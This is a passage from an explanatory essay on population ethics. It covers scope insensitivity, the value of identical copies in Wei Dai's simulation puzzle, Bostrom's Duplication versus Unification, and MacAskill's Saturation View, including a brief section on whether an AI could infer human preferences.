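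The commenter agreed that most people would change nothing, but thought this was only because brain modification is frightening. The commenter predicted that almost nobody would choose to divide, and that many would accept a milder change that made them care much more about strangers. Both sides were guessing, but these predictions are plausible. The milder change is also a fairer comparison, because Dai's version of multiplying puts humanity ahead of friends and family, which dividing does not do.

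Dai's second reply was that even if we want to live in a utopia where everyone cares about strangers, that doesn't tell us whether to become more caring while everyone else stays the same. Dai compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by betraying the other. Wanting both players to cooperate doesn't give either one a reason to cooperate alone. The commenter said that ordinary altruism isn't a game of this kind. That is true for someone who already cares about strangers, since helping them achieves what that person wants even if nobody returns the favour, but Dai was asking whether to become such a person.

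When the commenter accused Dai of arguing for dividing, Dai denied it and said the apparent symmetry meant "that we are confused and should be uncertain". Dai had also said in *Questioning the Foundations of EA* that the argument was not a conclusive case against effective altruism and that there were probably counterarguments Dai didn't know.

Someone who is unsure which view is right has no obvious way to choose a figure between $200 and $100 million. One method is to weight each view's value for a stranger by how likely that view is to be right, then add the results. At even odds, $100 and $0.0002 average to about $50. Even a 1% chance that multiplying is right gives about $1 per stranger, or $1 million for a million strangers, which is 5,000 times the original $200 offer. On this method, a little doubt about dividing is enough to make strangers matter a great deal. But it assumes that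 we can measure both views on one scale, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

### Could an AI work out what we want?

One might hope to build an AI that works out people's preferences from the people themselves, instead of arguing about which preferences to keep. A commenter suggested this under Dai's November 2009 post on identical copies, which are minds that run the same process on the same inputs and so have the same experiences without affecting one another. Dai had asked what our preferences about such copies ought to be. The commenter suspected that they are "whatever they actually are", a mass of detail that no simple principle captures, and thought describing them directly would be about as useful as looking for the animals whose shapes best match the continents. The commenter preferred to specify a process that gets the preferences out of people, considered as physical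 objects.

Dai agreed that somebody should explore this, but asked how anyone would know that the resulting preferences were right, since a subtle bug in the theory or the code might have corrupted them. Dai added that such an AI might be impossible to build, in which case people would still have to decide what to do.

Scope insensitivity shows how serious the first question is, even without a bug. A complete record of the person in the earlier example would include both the $100 for one stranger and the $200 for a million. One system could keep the $100 and multiply, another could keep the $200 and divide, and a third could leave both alone. The record could be cited in support of any of these choices. Dai raised a related difficulty in "Shut Up and Divide?", asking whether we have lived with some of our errors for so long that they have become an essential part of us. If so, a system that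 corrected every error would remove some of our values too.

The commenter didn't expect people to have a list of preferences to inspect. The system would act on the preferences directly, so its designers would have to understand the method and try it on simple cases first. Dai asked how simple, and suggested a hydrogen atom, a DNA molecule or a microbe. The commenter didn't know, and said that an atom might be no simpler than a person and that a suitable test case would probably have to be a closed world, such as a computer model with no outside connections. Dai had wanted some assurance that people could check the method on examples they understood before giving up control, and wasn't sure this provided it.

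## The same life or experience many times over

Repeated viewings of a film lose value partly because the same person sits through them all and gets bored. Identical copies of a person aren't bored by the repetition, because each lives its life once and knows nothing of the others. If the hundredth copy is worth less than the first, the reason can't be that it enjoys its life less. But the copies also differ from a hundred strangers. They all have the same thoughts and memories, so saving a hundred of them doesn't save a hundred different people.

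Dai raised this case in November 2009, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. He was partly answering Yudkowsky, who had argued that each person's values are complex but the method of adding them together should be simple. Dai thought copies were a reason to doubt the simple method.

### A hundred copies of the world

Dai imagines that Omega, an all-knowing being who appears in many such puzzles, tells you that you and everyone else live in a computer simulation. A hundred copies of the simulation are running in different parts of the real universe. They started with the same code and data, never communicate, and will stay identical until the universe ends. The organisation that runs them has almost run out of money. It can switch off 99 copies and keep one running permanently (option A), or it can gamble, with a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and a 99% chance of losing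 them all (option B). The organisation has no preference, so Omega lets you choose.

The organisation is indifferent between A and B because it values copies linearly. If each copy is worth 1, A is worth 1, and B is worth 0.01 × 100, which is also 1. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would. His intuition is that extra identical copies add little value, and that destroying some of them does little harm as long as one survives. He thinks this is also why people see so little value in a universe that a misguided AI has filled with copies of one blissful mind.

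Dai gives no formula, but a simple one shows how diminishing value would favour A. Suppose x copies are worth x/(x + 1). One copy is then worth 0.5, a hundred are worth about 0.99, and no number of copies is worth 1. A is therefore worth 0.5, and B is worth 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0099. A is also worth more than B on any other curve where each further copy adds less than the one before.

One commenter changed the puzzle by supposing that somebody else is running another 50 copies that are certain to continue. On the same curve, A now scores 0.98077, for 51 copies, and B scores 0.98052, for a 1% chance of 150 copies and a 99% chance of 50. The gap has shrunk from about 0.49 to about 0.0002, and the commenter thought this made being indifferent between A and B more reasonable.

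The small gap is a little misleading, because neither option can add much once 50 copies are safe. It helps to compare both options with switching off all hundred:

| Copies safe elsewhere | Value A adds | Value B adds | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 50.5 |
| 50 | 0.00038 | 0.00013 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000000100 | 0.0000000099 | 1.01 |

With 50 copies safe, A still adds almost three times as much as B. With 10,000 safe, A and B add nearly the same amount, because the curve is almost straight by then, like the square-root curve for strangers.

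So the case for A depends on how many copies exist elsewhere and whether they count. Dai noted that if copies in other quantum branches or possible worlds counted fully, we would hardly need to care about dying, but he had no theory of why they should count less. In the comments he suggested that the intuition covers only copies that are fairly near each other. He offered no solution, and in November 2025 he linked to the post again in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems related to AI risk that he thought might need explaining to a wider audience.

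### Is it only caution?

Perhaps people choose A because they dislike risk, just as many would take a certain $100 over a 1% chance of $10,000. Another commenter replied that people are cautious with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last. If caution about copies works the same way, that still doesn't explain why the first copy is worth more than the last, which was Dai's question.

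Another kind of caution could also lead people to choose A. If the hundred simulations were a hundred different worlds, many people would probably still keep one for certain, because losing everything seems especially terrible. Anyone who chooses A in both cases may be avoiding that risk rather than responding to the sameness of the copies.

A case without risk is more revealing. One commenter imagined nine identical copies of Bob and one Alice, all with equally good lives, and supposed that eight of the ten had to die. On linear valuation, saving two Bobs is as good as saving Bob and Alice. The commenter would spare Alice, which seems right.

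Some readers rejected Dai's intuition. Thirteen years later, one wrote that B was obviously right, because A makes 99 deaths certain while B is a brave gamble that everyone takes together. Another said that people choose A out of self-interest and that an impartial utilitarian would be indifferent between the two. But each copy has a 1% chance of surviving under either option, so a selfish copy has no reason to prefer A unless it regards another copy's survival as its own.

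### One experience or two?

Someone might also choose A because they doubt that a hundred copies have a hundred experiences. Three years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) had asked in *Quantity of experience* whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He called the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and argued for Duplication.

Bostrom's main argument against Unification concerns pain. If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in agony adds no pain, so suffering is no reason to avoid making the copy. Torturing a person would also add no pain if a brain in exactly the resulting state already existed somewhere. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that a distant copy could make torture any less wrong.

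He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification were true, nobody in such a universe could cause any pain or pleasure. In a smaller universe, Unification would mean that your brain might start producing experiences at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that existed nowhere else, and stop at 10:34.

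These are good reasons to think that two copies have two experiences, but they don't show how much the second one is worth. In the comments, Dai asked whether people prefer A because they half believe in Unification, or because they think that two identical streams of experience are not twice as valuable as one. A person can accept Duplication and still value the second stream less. Bostrom's example shows only that copying a pain makes things worse, though many people will feel that the copy is as bad as the original.

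### From exact copies to similar lives

Dai left near-copies for later, but a commenter suggested measuring the difference between two people and counting the second as that fraction of a person, up to a maximum of one. A copy with one changed memory would then add very little, while ordinary strangers would all count in full. Without the maximum, eccentrics would count for more than everybody else.

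In April 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published a much more developed theory of this kind, based on work with Christian Tarsney. Forethought's *The Saturation View* compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives. Hardly any two of these lives are alike, and the best are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

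On the total view, Homogeneity is better than Variety, because everyone in it is as well off as the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill explains why most other theories of population ethics give the same ranking. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person would be an improvement, since some people would gain and nobody would lose. The improved world would have the same levels of wellbeing as Homogeneity, so any theory that ranks worlds only by those levels must count the two as equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than the original Variety. If people can one day run minds on computers, the best use of any fixed stock of resources would be to find the most efficient happy life and copy it as often as possible.

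MacAskill thinks this is the wrong result, and one of his arguments is about a single life. Suppose you could live for an extremely long time and either have a wide range of wonderful experiences or repeat the best one without ever getting bored. He expects most people to choose the range. Since the repetition wouldn't bore them, that choice would show a preference for novelty.

The strength of the preference seems to depend on the experience. *Population ethics and the value of variety*, a LessWrong post, tests this with cases where a person forgets the first experience before repeating it. Eating the same ice cream twice is then plausibly twice as good as eating it once. Watching a great film twice is less appealing, and a musician who forgot a song and then wrote it again would be horrified to find out. So a person might accept endless repetition of simple pleasures but reject it for discovery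 and creative work.

MacAskill then extends the argument from one life to many. Utilitarians generally deny that the boundaries between people matter much in ethics, so if variety is good within a life, he says, it should have some value across lives too. But the earlier case for adding up strangers' lives relied on those boundaries, so someone who finds that case convincing has little reason to treat a universe of separate people as one long life. The analogy can also favor sameness. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that if people want to keep one religion throughout their lives, the same reasoning makes it better for everyone to share a religion.

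### How the Saturation View counts

On the Saturation View, an experience is worth less when many very similar ones exist, and the total value of similar experiences has an upper limit. Forethought's draft illustrates this with a square grid of nine cells, each representing a type of experience. The middle cell is for experiences that are barely good or bad, and the eight around it are for stronger ones. A strong good experience divides its wellbeing equally between its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A cell that receives x units has a value of x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 as x grows but never reaches it.

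Copies of one experience can affect at most six cells, its own and five neighbours, so their total value stays below 6 however many there are. A varied world can affect all nine cells, so its value can approach 9. For example, 600 units of wellbeing from copies of one experience can put 100 units in each of six cells, which scores 5.94. Doubling the number of copies would raise that score only to 5.97. The original 600 units, divided equally among the eight outer types, would score about 8.85.

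The full theory replaces the grid with a continuous space of types, in which each experience affects only a tiny region. It adds up the value across the space and subtracts a corresponding total for suffering.

The grid makes copies lose value much faster than MacAskill intends. On its curve, a second unit of wellbeing in a cell adds only a third as much as the first. He prefers a curve that stays almost straight until there are enormous numbers of copies, and suggests x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10) as one option. At half its maximum, this curve is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line, and he suggests it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get that far.

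A second copy is therefore worth almost as much as the first, as MacAskill stresses in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*. He thinks two blissful copies are a lot better than one. So the theory doesn't support Dai's intuition that a hundred copies are worth barely more than one. With so few copies, A and B are almost exactly equal in value, much as they are on linear valuation. Someone who strongly prefers A because the copies are identical needs a curve that flattens far sooner.

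MacAskill also considered basing the theory on Unification, but then an exact copy would add nothing, while a copy who saw a slightly different shade in the background would add full value. The best future might then contain a huge number of lives that differed only in trivial details. The Saturation View avoids this by treating exact copies and near-copies almost alike.

### Who benefits from variety?

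Some readers thought Homogeneity was better, and MacAskill accepts that his theory will have little appeal for them. Others may prefer Variety for reasons the example was supposed to exclude. One reader of Forethought's newsletter noted that everyone in Homogeneity is a copy of a person whose friends don't exist there. Either their relationships are fake or they live only among duplicates of themselves. The example stipulates that they are doing extremely well anyway, but that is hard to keep in mind while picturing such a world.

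A cleaner test is to copy a whole planet, because people on each Earth would have real friends who differed from them. Another reader thought that an improved Earth, repeated many times, was not obviously worse than a more varied universe. If the preference for variety weakens in this case, some of it was probably concern for the people living in the repetitive universe.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, and that a theorist can't work out the answer beforehand. MacAskill grants that variety is useful, but thinks Homogeneity is worse even apart from that usefulness. The usefulness of variety could explain how people came to prefer it without showing that the preference is a mistake, as in Yudkowsky's evolutionary account of boredom.

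A sharper objection, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. If one of the people made worse off complained, you could point out that the universe was now more varied, but no one in it would benefit from that.

MacAskill replies that he is making a claim about the pattern of value in the world, and that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake makes claims of the same kind. That is true, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only benefits to individuals count. He also compares the person who loses out with a single moment in a varied life. At that moment you might complain about not having the best possible experience, but your life as a whole is richer. This reply is weaker, because the person having the lesser moment also has the rest of the life, whereas nobody in Variety enjoys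 everyone else's experiences.

A commenter on the LessWrong post illustrated the same point with a choice between saving eleven identical people and ten different ones. The eleven could argue that they outnumber the ten, and that each of their lives matters as much to the person living it as anyone's does. Another commenter thought that identical people might prefer to save someone different. On the version of the Saturation View that MacAskill favours, saving the eleven would normally be better, because copies lose hardly any value at such small numbers.

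### Distant lives

If similar experiences reduce each other's value, then how much good we do here can depend on what is happening in distant galaxies. Forethought's draft accepts this as a drawback of valuing variety but argues that the effect is usually negligible, because alien lives make a difference only if they closely resemble ours and exist in huge numbers. MacAskill also thinks it can be reasonable to take distant lives into account. For example, if perfect replicas of ancient Egypt had already existed trillions of times, it would seem better to create something new.

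Bostrom's infinite universe is a harder case for any theory on which the value of copies approaches a limit. If every possible human experience already occurs infinitely often, the value of each is already at its limit, and nothing we do can add more. Bostrom used this kind of universe to argue against Unification, but the objection applies to these theories too. Dai's suggestion that only nearby copies count would avoid the problem, but it would need an explanation of why distance matters.

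MacAskill admits that we may live in such a universe. He leans towards using hyperreal numbers, which include positive quantities smaller than any ordinary fraction. A good life would then always add some value, even if only a tiny amount, and people could still compare their options. The total view has a similar problem, because adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it unchanged. Someone who counts every life separately may be unable to compare whole universes, but they can still say that a rescue did a lot of good locally, whereas on the Saturation View even the local good is tiny.

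### Repeated suffering

MacAskill regards the treatment of suffering as the strongest argument against his theory. If the badness of similar suffering also has a limit, then once enough people have been tortured in one way, torturing another adds almost nothing to the total badness, even though the new victim suffers just as much as the first. The theory would even imply that, in some situations, adding any amount of further torture along with one life barely worth living is better than doing nothing.

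He could avoid this by letting suffering, but not happiness, add up without limit. But then enough suffering would outweigh any possible amount of happiness, and even a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh a near-certainty of the best possible future. Cosmos Institute presents this as a dilemma with no third option.

Forethought's draft argues that the problem isn't unique to views that value variety. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering. You can either do nothing or do something that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. On any theory that limits how bad the world can get and ranks acts by expected value, acting is better than doing nothing if the existing suffering is great enough. MacAskill would set the limit so high that only astronomical numbers of near-copies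 could cause the problem, but he accepts that this doesn't remove it.

It is also unclear whether variety makes suffering worse. MacAskill weakly feels that a hell with many different tortures is worse than one that repeats the worst of them, but other readers don't. To accommodate them, he suggests treating all suffering as a single type. But if there is a limit, that would make the other problem worse, because any kind of suffering would reduce the weight of every other kind.
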